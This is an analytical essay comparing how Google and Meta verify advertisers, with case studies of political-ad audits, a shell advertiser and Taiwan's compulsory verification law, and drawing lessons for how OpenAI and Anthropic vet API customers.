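# Advertiser verification on ad platforms and its lessons for vetting frontier model API customers

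## How advertisers and model API customers open accounts

Advertiser verification is an advertising platform's check, usually using official documents, that an advertiser is the person or company it claims to be. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sell ads to millions of customers whom their staff never meet. Most of these customers sell ordinary products such as pizza or shoes, but some are fraudsters who advertise fake investment schemes or shops that never ship anything. Verification is one way platforms try to keep them out.

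Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, face a problem similar to that of ad platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers. One customer may use it to draft marketing copy and another to look for security holes in somebody else's network. The labs have started to adopt versions of "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks to identify their customers and judge the risk they pose. Ad platforms have been doing this for longer and with far more customers, so their record is some evidence of what the labs can expect, though how good that evidence is depends on how similar the two businesses are.

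### One ad, from sign-up to the user's screen

A small shop that wants to advertise on Facebook first needs a user account, which takes little more than a name and a birthdate, according to a 2025 Reuters series on Meta by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham that The Pulitzer Prizes honoured and republished. The shop also supplies a means of payment. At this point, nobody has verified any of this information. Even unverified payment details can connect one account to another. For example, when Google pauses an advertiser's account, it may also pause other accounts that use the same payment method.

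Whether the shop must prove who it is depends on the platform. In *Advertiser verification*, Google commits to checking every advertiser eventually. It checks some sooner, for reasons such as suspicious behaviour, ads for industries like financial services, ads that appear on searches for a brand, and use of features that people often misuse. Google usually sets a deadline and may restrict some of the advertiser's ads in the meantime. In some cases it pauses the account until the check is complete.

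Meta is more selective. It may demand verification because of where an advertiser's ads run, a history of breaking its rules, or a type of ad that attracts abuse. In March 2026, Meta set a goal for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses, and Meta gave a local ice cream shop as an example, so the lamp shop may never have to show Meta a document. Because the target is a share of revenue, a platform with many tiny customers could reach it while most of its accounts stayed unverified.

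Next the shop writes its ad, and Meta learns what it sells, whom it wants to reach and where a click will lead. Review starts automatically, before the ad runs. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review relies mainly on automated tools, typically takes less than 24 hours, and may cover the ad's images, video, text and targeting as well as the web page it links to. Google has a similar process and says in *About the ad review process* that it reviews most ads within one business day. Any edit to an ad starts the review again. Both companies can reject an ad. Meta can also restrict the account behind it, and may re-review an ad at any time after it goes live, which matters because the advertiser can change the destination page after the first review.

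Ad platforms have restricted tiers of their own. Anyone can open an account, but advertising some products requires separate approval, even if the ad itself follows the platform's rules. Meta requires written permission in advance for ads for online gambling, dating services and cryptocurrency trading platforms, and anyone who wants to advertise addiction treatment to people in the United States needs a certificate from an outside company, LegitScript.

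An ad that passes review still has to win an auction. Meta runs one whenever a person opens Facebook or Instagram, billions of times a day, and the highest offer does not always win. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes an "effective bid" that combines the advertiser's offer with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. Suppose the lamp shop will pay up to $10 for a sale and Meta's software predicts a 2% chance that this person will buy. Showing the ad is then worth $10 × 0.02, or 20 cents. A rival's ad with a $15 offer and a 1% chance is worth 15 cents, so it loses on these two factors alone. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists a third factor, the ad's quality and relevance.

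When someone searches on Google, the system finds the ads whose keywords match, then discards those that target another country or have failed review. As Google explains in *The ad auction*, it also drops ads that miss a minimum standard and orders the rest by a score called Ad Rank. The score reflects the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, and the context of the search, including the searcher's location, device and time of day. A better ad can therefore take a higher position at a lower price.

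Meta also uses its ad auction to control fraud. Before the bidding, its systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. When Meta suspects an advertiser but isn't certain enough to remove it, the advertiser must pay more to win. Reuters dates this "penalty bid" to 2024. The rest of the auction doesn't filter out fraud, because a convincing scam ad can draw as many clicks as an honest one. According to internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to their interests.

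Once the lamp ad runs, the platform sees who clicks on it and who complains. Google's ad disclosures show a verified advertiser's name and location. Google also publishes the advertiser's ads, when and where they ran, and any removals or suspensions for legal or policy reasons.

### One API customer, from sign-up to the first request

A small software firm that wants to put Claude inside its customer-service product can go directly to Anthropic and open an account in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. According to Anthropic's *I created a Claude Console organization*, the firm is asked for some information about itself and its intended use, then for payment details and a prepaid balance. (Subscribers to some Claude plans can claim monthly API credits without adding a payment method.) The firm then creates an API key, a secret string that its software sends with every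 request. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each response carries the identifier of the organization behind the key, so every request is tied to an account. The identifier does not establish that the account belongs to the firm it names.

From the first request, the lab sees the customer's work in the customer's own words, which no ad platform sees. But it has very little time to review each request. Google can hold an ad for a business day, while a customer-service product would be unusable if each answer took a day.

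The labs do limit a new customer's volume of use. Anthropic places each organization on a usage tier that caps its monthly spending and the number of requests it can send per minute, partly to manage capacity and partly to prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase will move a customer up, though a customer using at least half of its current limit can ask for more. OpenAI's tiers, according to its *Rate limits*, rise automatically with total credit purchases, and the lowest paid tier starts at $5. A volume cap limits the damage a new customer can do before anybody notices, but a tier that rises with spending reveals little about the customer beyond its budget. Usage tiers are separate from tiered access, in which a lab gives vetted customers capabilities that it withholds from everyone else.

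For ordinary use, then, our firm may get its first model response without showing an identity document. OpenAI and Anthropic run document checks only for some purposes. Anthropic runs them for "a few use cases" (*Identity verification on Claude*), and OpenAI asks for business verification, identity verification or both before it opens certain products and models (*API Organization Verification*). A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access it already had. OpenAI now sells advertising too, and it asks advertisers only for business verification, not personal ID.

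The firm could also have reached Claude without dealing with Anthropic directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer the model through their cloud services, where the customer uses its existing cloud account, credentials and bill. On some of these services Anthropic operates the model itself; on others, including Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company does. Bedrock is a catalogue of models from many developers, and since October 2025 a customer no longer has to activate them one by one, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

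Anthropic's models are a mild exception to this. A first-time customer must fill in a form with its company name, website, industry, intended users and purpose, and a student without a company can give a GitHub profile instead. *Request access to models* says that AWS grants access as soon as the form is submitted, which leaves no time for anybody to read it first. One form covers every account in the same AWS organization, and one of Bedrock's technical entry points does not require it. AWS's separate cloud for US government work is stricter, because the answers there can lead to a refusal. The ordinary form does very little to keep anyone out, but it gives a later investigator something to check a customer's conduct against.

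### What the two businesses have in common

Ad platforms and AI labs both sell by self-service. A stranger can become a paying customer in minutes without a salesperson, which makes it possible to serve so many small firms. Every check added at signup also burdens honest customers.

Ad platforms and AI labs also both have a harmful minority among their customers and earn money from it. The best-known estimate comes from Meta, which projected in internal documents that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" and included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected one. It is also a share of revenue, and the share of customers could be quite different. No comparable estimate for API customers has come to light. Labs have the same incentive to keep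 harmful customers, though, because they charge them the same price per request as anyone else and lose income by turning them away.

Harm is harder to detect on a model API than on an ad platform. Ads appear in public, and the platform users they harm can report them. A model's answer goes back to the customer who asked for it, and any victim is elsewhere and may never learn that a model was involved. The request itself may not show whether the customer intends harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, which either a responsible programmer or an attacker might do. I expect this difference to limit how far the evidence from advertising applies to model APIs, especially for the parts of vetting that depend on complaints.

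### The three parts of vetting

Ad platforms and labs deal with all this through some mixture of an identity check, a fraud score and human review.

An identity check ties an account to a real person or registered company, usually by comparing official documents with what the customer has claimed. Companies use it to catch impostors and people who open accounts under invented names. It also makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new identity. It does not show what a customer intends to do, so a properly registered company can still run a scam under its own name.

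A fraud score is an automated estimate of the probability that an account is fraudulent. Companies use it to catch customers who passed document checks, or never faced any, but whose behaviour looks suspicious. Software can score every account continually, which staff could not do. Someone still has to choose the ban threshold, the score above which the platform removes an account. A low threshold produces more false positives, which are legitimate customers flagged, blocked or banned. The closest equivalent OpenAI describes is a set of automated monitors for signs of suspicious cyber activity, which it acknowledges may interfere with developers doing legitimate security work.

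Human reviewers handle cases that software cannot settle or gets wrong. Meta uses human reviewers only in some cases, and advertisers can request another review of a rejected ad or restricted account. Anthropic customers who run out of verification attempts can write to the company, and a Safeguards team reviews appeals against bans. OpenAI does not allow manual overrides of its verification results, although some customers may get a retry or an appeal.

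One part of the process can also trigger another. Suspicious behaviour is one reason Google demands documents, and some suspended advertisers must complete verification before they can appeal.

### From political ads to restricted models, 2018 to 2026

Identity checks for advertisers began with political ads. In 2018, after the discovery that Russian operatives had bought ads around the 2016 US election, Facebook began asking buyers of political ads in the United States for proof of identity and location. Google announced a programme for all advertisers in 2020. *Advertiser Identity Verification*, a glossary entry by the ad agency StubGroup, also dates the global rollout from that year, and Google still calls the rollout gradual.

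Governments then began to require the verification that companies had been introducing at their own pace. Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law in 2024 that requires platforms to verify advertisers, and Singapore imposed verification requirements on Facebook under its Online Criminal Harms Act. In October 2025 Meta extended its checks in Thailand to comply with local rules. Advertisers who met Meta's risk criteria would have to verify who benefits from their ads and who pays for them, even when the ads were part of a global campaign (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*).

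The labs began checking identity in April 2025, when OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organization" status that gave access to its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the status required a government-issued ID, and that each ID could verify only one organization. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that bases access to stronger cybersecurity capabilities on identity and trust. In April it added tiers, and approved users in the top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview more tightly, to about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

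Advertiser verification is still unsettled. On 3 December 2026 the European Union's top regulator warned Meta to overhaul its handling of scam ads or face a possible fine (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The preliminary findings call for easier reporting by users and, according to *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026), better advertiser verification.

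## What an identity check establishes

Two advertisers can both count as verified after very different checks. Google's *Tasks required for Advertiser verification* lists more than a dozen tasks, and each advertiser must complete one or more of them, depending on its account and billing setup. In the United States, one person may have to upload a passport, while another may only have to enter a code sent to a phone or supply a Social Security number. Google asks for photo ID if the code or the number fails several times, which suggests that a phone code is the only identity check for some advertisers.

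### Google's check, step by step

The fuller version of the check starts with a document. An American individual can use a passport, a driving licence, a state identity card or a green card. Google's *Document requirements for advertiser verification* says the ID must be current, the image must be in colour, and the details must exactly match the advertiser's payments profile, the record Google uses for billing. The match proves little, because the advertiser can edit the profile name during verification. It matters more whether the document is genuine and belongs to the person who sent it, and a picture of a card can't establish either. According to the Reuters series that The Pulitzer Prizes republished, consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business reported that advertisers there use AI to generate fake documents in case Meta asks for them.

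A selfie ties the ID to a living person. Google asks some advertisers for a video selfie and compares it with their photo ID. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes Persona's description of its usual process. Persona, a verification company that both OpenAI and Anthropic have used, checks the details on the ID against official databases and other information the customer has supplied. It then tests whether the selfie shows a live person and compares the face with the ID photo.

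A customer who passes has shown that somebody who looks like the cardholder was in front of a camera at that moment. This makes it harder for a fraudster who has only a stolen scan of a passport, but it doesn't show who logs in the next day. At Google, only an administrator of the payments profile takes the selfie, and other people may use the account. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, raised a similar problem with OpenAI's check in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025), saying that criminals can get into a machine that is logging in and hijack the credential.

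For a company, Google also looks for a business record. The advertiser can enter a D-U-N-S number, an identifier from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, but after three failed attempts it has to send documents instead. In the United States these include a letter from the tax authority, a state certificate of incorporation and a credit report. Google may also ask for photo ID from an "authorized representative", who only has to be an administrator of the ads account or the payments profile. The ID can come from any country.

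Google uses a six-digit code to link the administrator to the company. It sends the code to a phone number or email address that the ads account already lists for the organization, so entering the code shows that the advertiser controls that phone or mailbox. Advertisers without a verification deadline can skip this step without consequences.

For the payment check, Google makes a temporary charge of no more than $1.95, and the advertiser copies the last six digits of the entry from its bank records. This stops someone who has only a stolen card number, but it does not show whose money is in the account.

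Google then publishes the advertiser's name and location next to its ads. If the payer's name differs from the verified name, the disclosure adds an "Ads funded by" line, which uses the name on the payments profile unless the advertiser changes it. A customer who expected to buy from a well-known bank can notice that an unfamiliar company paid for the ad, and a victim has a name to give the police. The disclosure helps only if somebody reads it, and an unfamiliar name is not suspicious in itself, since most people haven't heard of most small businesses.

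A further task, the review of business operations, comes closer to establishing who will use the account, but Google says that most advertisers will never see it. The advertiser has to disclose any marketing agency with access to the account, anyone else who logs in, the owner of the website and the business that delivers the product. Google wants evidence of each relationship, such as a contract, an invoice or an email from the other company. Much of that evidence comes from the advertiser and its partners, so the review is best at catching people who give inconsistent information.

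Google promises only its "best efforts" to verify what advertisers submit, and accepts no responsibility for what they do afterwards. An advertiser who passes has shown that a document matches a person, and sometimes that a company record matches an account. The check does not establish what that person intends or who will be using the account next month. Google may ask for verification again after a visible change such as a new billing address, but an advertiser can hand over a password without causing any such change.

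### Beijing Tengze's address

A company record can describe a business that barely exists. In 2024 Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, alongside BMW and Chanel. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and began charging it more to advertise. When Reuters went to the company's listed address, it found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, where the address did not exist. By then, according to Chinese business records, the company had shut down. Meta said it had cut ties with the company but did not say when.

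The records also named a majority owner, who controlled several other companies that advertised on Facebook and Instagram. The registry still listed one of them, in Shenzhen, as an active business. Reuters found an empty office with trash on the floor, and the building's superintendent said the company had left abruptly in the spring of 2024 after missing rent payments. Several months later, the company was recruiting specialists in social media advertising and gave priority to people with experience distributing "small black goods", Mandarin slang for black-market products.

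Reuters did not report which documents, if any, Meta had asked Beijing Tengze to provide, so this may not be a case of a failed document check. But the company would probably have passed one. It had a registration, an owner and an address, and the address on its certificate probably matched the one on its account. A recent utility bill, which Google sometimes accepts as proof of address, might have been harder to produce. A visit was enough to reveal the problem, but no platform can visit millions of advertisers.

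The registration was still useful because it gave reporters an owner's name, which they used to find his other companies. A fraud investigator at Meta could have done the same, which is a reason to collect company records even when they would not keep a customer out.

### What Meta asks for, and what more would cost

Most advertisers on Meta can start with only an email address or phone number, plus the name and birthdate they type in to open a user account. Unless Meta verifies these details, it does not know who the customer is. An internal analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Because the figure includes "low quality" products, it is hard to say how many of these advertisers were fraudsters. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

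Universal verification, under which every advertiser must pass the check before running any ads, would cost Meta about $2 billion to implement, according to its documents. In 2024 Meta consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google and learned that the price would be at least $20 per advertiser. Staff noted that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. Stone told Reuters that Meta decided against the vendor because its process took too long, regardless of cost.

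Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, so the $2 billion for checks is about 1.2% of one year's revenue, while a 4.8% loss of revenue would be about $7.9 billion. Most of the expected cost was therefore lost business.

Verified sources supplied 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024. If the estimated worst case was a loss of 4.8% of total revenue, Meta's staff expected to keep roughly nine-tenths of the other 45%, presumably because the advertisers behind it would pass the check. The lost tenth would have included fraudsters and some honest shops unwilling to do the paperwork. The published figures do not separate the two groups, which matters because the check is meant to remove the fraudsters.

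The $20 fee matters most for very small customers. If a shop spends $50 to test Facebook ads, verifying it would use up 40% of what it pays. This is a reasonable argument for checking small advertisers later or more cheaply, but a much weaker one for leaving large advertisers such as Beijing Tengze unchecked.

### Political ads and who gets checked

A platform that checks only some of its customers needs a way to pick them. Political ads on Facebook are a well-studied case. Rules that Facebook introduced in 2018 required buyers of these ads to prove their identity and location and to name the payer in a "Paid for by" line at the top of the ad.

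VICE News reporters tested that line shortly before the midterm elections of the same year. *We posed as 100 senators to run ads on Facebook* (2018) describes how they applied to run ads on behalf of every sitting US senator, using ten empty Facebook pages for invented groups such as "Ninja Turtles PAC". Facebook approved all 100 names, typically within a few minutes. In a test the week before, it had approved Vice President Mike Pence and the Islamic State group but turned down Hillary Clinton and Mark Zuckerberg. The reporters did not buy any ads, so their test does not show whether Facebook would have stopped the ads at a later stage. Facebook acknowledged that it should never have approved the senators' names.

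The identity check had arguably worked. Applicants had to send an image of a valid driving licence and the last four digits of a Social Security number. *Warner, Klobuchar Urge Zuckerberg to Address Loopholes in Facebook's Ads Transparency Tool* (2018) recounts that the reporters had to verify their identities and US addresses before they could lie about who was paying. Facebook knew who had filled in the form but did not check what they wrote about who was paying.

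Users could see a false or unhelpful label even when the platform had verified the person behind it. ProPublica's *A Mysterious Facebook Group Is Using Bernie Sanders’ Image* describes a page called America Progress Now, which urged progressives to vote for Green Party candidates in seven competitive races. Its ads had at least 108,000 views. Facebook had authorized the page to name itself as the payer, and said it had received either a tax number or an election-commission number. Reporters could not find the group in election-commission records or the corporate databases they searched, and the tenants they met at its listed address in the Bronx had never heard of it. Facebook told ProPublica that it could not "scalably" verify that the labels were accurate.

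Facebook relies on advertisers to declare that an ad is political, and the identity requirement follows from that declaration, so an advertiser who declares nothing may never be checked. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva et al., 2020) looked for undeclared political ads during Brazil's 2018 elections. It used software to examine 38,110 ads that volunteers had seen on Facebook and identified 835, or 2.2%, as political but undeclared. A few of these advertisers had included the disclaimer that Brazilian election law requires, so they were hardly hiding that their ads were political, but they still had not declared them to Facebook.

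The most thorough audit is *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* by Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022). From July 2020 to February 2021, they used Facebook's public Ad Library to collect the ads of every page that had recently run a political ad. They tried to visit each page once a day, and rechecked each ad 14 days after first seeing it to find out whether Facebook had since marked it as political. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages, including 4.2 million that either the advertiser had declared as political or Facebook had detected as political.

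To count the political ads that Facebook had missed, the researchers needed to identify them without relying on Facebook or on their own opinions. Facebook's rules require candidates, parties and other political figures to declare every ad, whatever it is about, so the researchers listed pages that clearly belonged to such advertisers and counted their undeclared ads. Of 122,973 undeclared ads, Facebook caught 6,010 (4.9%) and missed 116,963.

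The 4.9% covers only the ads that political advertisers failed to declare, and these advertisers declared the great majority of their ads without prompting. Facebook missed about 4.5% of all ads from these advertisers' pages worldwide and about 1% of those from American pages, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. The audit also leaves out ads Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook has said it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertisers had not completed authorization.

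Facebook also took down many ads that were not political. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had removed as undeclared political ads. They judged that 55% were not political and could not agree on another 23%. The mistakes included ads for ordinary commercial products, health notices about COVID-19 and ads for a shop called "Mayors". Laura Edelson, one of the lead researchers, called Facebook's methods "rudimentary", according to Michigan Public (2021).

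*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook in 2018 that were not about elections, including ads for Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of them, about 4%, and Google prohibited none. The 55% is instead the share of removed ads on Facebook that were innocent. It can be high even when Facebook removes only a small share of innocent ads, because there are many more innocent ads than undeclared political ones.

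Facebook's identity check did not stop some advertisers from breaking its rules. Facebook suspended political ads in the United States after the 2020 election. The audit by Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the vote and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. Facebook had identity details for these pages because advertisers had to complete authorization before they could declare an ad. The researchers did not read all the later ads, and some may have been harmless, but they considered them very likely political. The check may have failed to deter these advertisers because Facebook seldom imposed lasting penalties. All 75 pages with the most detected violations went on advertising.

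### OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks on ordinary customers

OpenAI requires verification for access to particular products, so its check does not rely on customers to declare what they want to use. When it introduced Verified Organization status in April 2025, developers on its three lowest paid usage tiers needed that status to use the new o3 and o4-mini models, according to a developer's summary in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Developers on the top two tiers could use the models without verification, but could not receive summaries of the models' reasoning. Because usage tiers rise with spending, OpenAI was in effect accepting a payment history as a partial substitute for ID.

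OpenAI's stated reason was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. It did not answer when IT Brew asked which threats it had in mind. One may have been distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Three months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to the Chinese lab DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Withholding reasoning summaries would be consistent with a concern about distillation, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

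When OpenAI launched ID verification, one person's ID could verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organization, so every additional account requires another person's ID, though a bought or borrowed identity would satisfy that requirement. Its business verification can require a registration number, official documents and an account of how the company intends to use OpenAI, and it may include risk screening. The question about intended use goes beyond a document check, but the customer supplies the answer.

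Litan pointed out to IT Brew that OpenAI was verifying organizations, not individual users. This matters more for an API than for an ad account, because once one administrator of a software firm has shown a driving licence, the firm's staff, its automated systems and the customers of its product can all send requests under its name. Litan called the ID check a "baby step" and wanted companies to monitor every interaction with the model as well.

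Anthropic's check on ordinary users is more selective. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that some users might have to show a government ID and take a selfie. Anthropic says it may ask for these when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Only the first works like OpenAI's product rule. An integrity check depends on Anthropic deciding which accounts to examine, and it could miss people the way Facebook missed undeclared political ads. No audit like the one of Facebook has tested either lab's choices.

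### Privacy and the Russian passport complaints

People who pass these checks also give up personal data. The developer who started the forum thread objected to supplying biometric data that could be lost if a verification company went bankrupt or was hacked. Another participant argued that the process broke an Oregon law on reading driving licences. The law, as quoted in the thread, lets a business swipe a licence to verify a customer who pays by a method other than cash, but bars the business from storing what it reads. A court would have to decide whether photographing a licence for an online check counts as swiping.

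Others had more practical complaints. Several developers got stuck when a verification link expired after a failed first attempt, and neither Persona nor OpenAI's support staff could help them. A solo developer trying to start a company wrote that the episode was a reason to line up alternatives to OpenAI. These are only a few posts, and people whose verification took three minutes had little reason to write, so we can't tell from the thread how common the failures were. But the posts do show that a check can burden customers as well as cost the platform about $20.

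Anthropic has tried to answer the privacy objection in advance. Persona holds the ID and the selfie, and Anthropic says it looks at them only when needed, for example to review an appeal, and will not train models on them. Anthropic also says it uses the data only to confirm who a user is. That is harder to reconcile with how identity checks work, because a check can also reveal facts that count against a user who is exactly who they claim to be. A passport shows a date of birth and a nationality, and Anthropic's published reasons for banning an account after verification include being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location.

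The Moscow Times' Russian-language report *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) described users in Russia who had been losing access to Claude since 1 October 2026, with emails from Anthropic that cited suspicious signals. One was an executive at the Russian technology company Yandex. On 29 October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents.

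The most detailed complaint came from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. The user wrote on Reddit that Anthropic suspended their account immediately after they submitted a Russian passport, two days after it had taken a subscription payment. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) also described similar reports from Georgia and Armenia. One user shared an unauthenticated message, according to which automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and staff had reviewed them.

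Anthropic has not confirmed why it closed these accounts, and its published rules do not make Russian citizenship a ground for suspension. The timing of the New Zealand case does point to the passport. But the complaints on social media come from people who lost access, and Russians whose passports caused no trouble would have had little reason to post. The signals may also have come first and prompted both the identity check and the ban, in which case the passport was incidental. Users reported closures inside Russia at the start of the month, before anybody blamed passports, which makes this explanation more plausible for at least some of the accounts.

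Reports about Chinese passports are mixed as well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, some users said their accounts were closed after they verified with one, while others said they could still use Claude. That would be odd if Anthropic were banning all Chinese nationals. The policy that took effect on 12 November bars people and businesses in unsupported regions, along with overseas companies controlled from them. A passport is poor evidence here because it records citizenship, while the rule depends on where a person lives. The New Zealand visa would have been better evidence, but Anthropic does not list it among the common forms of ID for its check.

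## What happened to scam ads where verification became compulsory

Taiwan and Singapore have made Meta verify every advertiser who wants to reach people there, so they are the closest thing to a test of universal verification. In Meta's own tests, scam ads dropped by at most 29% immediately, while Taiwan's government reports drops of more than 90% over a longer period. Part of the improvement came from shifting scam ads to other countries, where Meta kept showing the blocked ads.

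### Taiwan's rules

Taiwan's verification rules began with financial ads. Over about six weeks in the spring of 2023, its financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, found 1,615 likely investment scam ads on Meta, which removed 83% of them, and 105 on Google, which removed 24% (Taipei Times, 2023). The same year, Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products.

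Meta was slow to comply. Taiwanese regulators privately told it to verify financial advertisers and to act on fraud reports within 24 hours, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained and described in an investigation republished by Carrier Management. Meta asked for more time, got it, and still did not satisfy them.

Between June 2023 and June 2024, Taiwanese police asked ad platforms to take down more than 130,000 ads for investment scams. From April to June 2024, 46,517 of the requests went to Meta and 1,466 to Google, according to the National Police Agency's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告* (2024). The police complained that ads much like those they had already reported kept appearing.

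In 2024 Taiwan extended the duty to all advertisers through its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. The detailed rules took effect on 30 November 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report to the legislature, *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2025). Platforms must verify both who places an ad and who pays for it.

The check is not especially demanding. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*, the advertiser sends an identity document or company registration, and the platform confirms it by one of several methods, such as a live video, a bank account match or a one-time password. A fraudster with somebody else's papers would therefore not always have to show a face. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, a law firm's summary, adds that platforms must show users the advertiser's name and area and check the information at least four times a year. The repeat checks help catch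 accounts that change hands after they pass.

The threat of fines in Taiwan changed Meta's behaviour. Meta staff wrote that regulators would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there and concluded that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying.

Meta's staff estimated that ads breaking its rules on scams and banned products made up 18% of its advertising revenue in Taiwan, or about $342 million a year, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion. Some 10,600 fines would have equaled that total, and the police had reported more than four times as many scam ads on Meta in a single quarter. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines. Its documents indicate that it could do the same in any other country in less than six weeks.

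The fines Taiwan imposed were far smaller than those it had threatened. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) for twice failing to disclose who was behind an ad (Taipei Times, 2025). A fine of NT$15 million followed in June for "systemic deficiencies" in how Meta managed its ads (TVBS News, *Taiwan fines Meta NT$15 million over Facebook ad system*, 2025). Another fine of NT$2.5 million in August covered 1,763 infractions, or less than $50 each, and 1,686 of them concerned missing information about advertisers (Taipei Times, 2025). The threat had evidently been enough to make Meta build the system, but Meta was still not disclosing everything it should.

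### Why one figure is 29% and the other 96%

In Meta's tests, compulsory verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Reuters gave this figure for Taiwan and Singapore together and did not describe the method, so it is unclear whether Meta compared each country with its own earlier figures or with other countries.

The count also depends on what Meta regards as a scam, so it could miss many ads that the police would include. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams in late 2024, Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its rules, according to the Reuters series republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to be large technology companies.

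Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. The ministry did not credit verification alone. Over the same period, the government had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, partnered with companies to detect scams and begun fining Meta.

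The ministry's percentages probably come from scans of ad platforms that it has run since December 2023. In the worst week of 2024 the scans found 77,484 high-risk financial and investment ads, and in the worst week for impersonation ads they found 38,139. By January 2025 the weekly averages were 5,282 and 902, which are 93% and 98% below those peaks. By June 2026 they were about 388 and 670, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026).

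Measuring from the worst week makes any fall look larger, because scam ads come in waves and an average month would look low beside the peak even if the government had done nothing. The timing also makes it harder to credit verification, since most of the fall had happened within two months of the rules taking effect and some of it may have come earlier. The weekly counts for October and November 2024 would help to settle this, but the ministry's reports give only the peaks and the later averages.

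If the 96% and 94% come from this series, there were about 3,100 investment ads and 2,300 impersonation ads a week in late 2025. Impersonation ads would then have more than doubled between January and late 2025, during the first full year of compulsory verification, before falling again in 2026.

The two results can both be true if verification accounted for only a small part of the drop. If there were 100 scam ads before the rules, a 29% cut would leave 71 and a 96% cut would leave 4, so the other measures would have to account for 67 of the remaining 71. This arithmetic may understate verification's effect, since knowing who advertisers are makes it easier to ban or prosecute them. Stone, the Meta spokesman, told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". He was defending Meta's decision not to verify everyone, but Taiwan's experience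 is consistent with what he said.

Both figures lack the most important comparison, with what would have happened in Taiwan without the rules. A similar country without compulsory verification, measured the same way over the same weeks, would have been a reasonable substitute.

Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission kept its own tally of scam ads on Meta and Google, which rose 7.1% in the first five months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, to 23,330 (陳, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with a 93% fall in the ministry's scans. The commission's tally may depend on how many ads its staff have time to look for, in which case it could stay level while the total fell. The ministry's scans could also have missed scammers who changed their wording.

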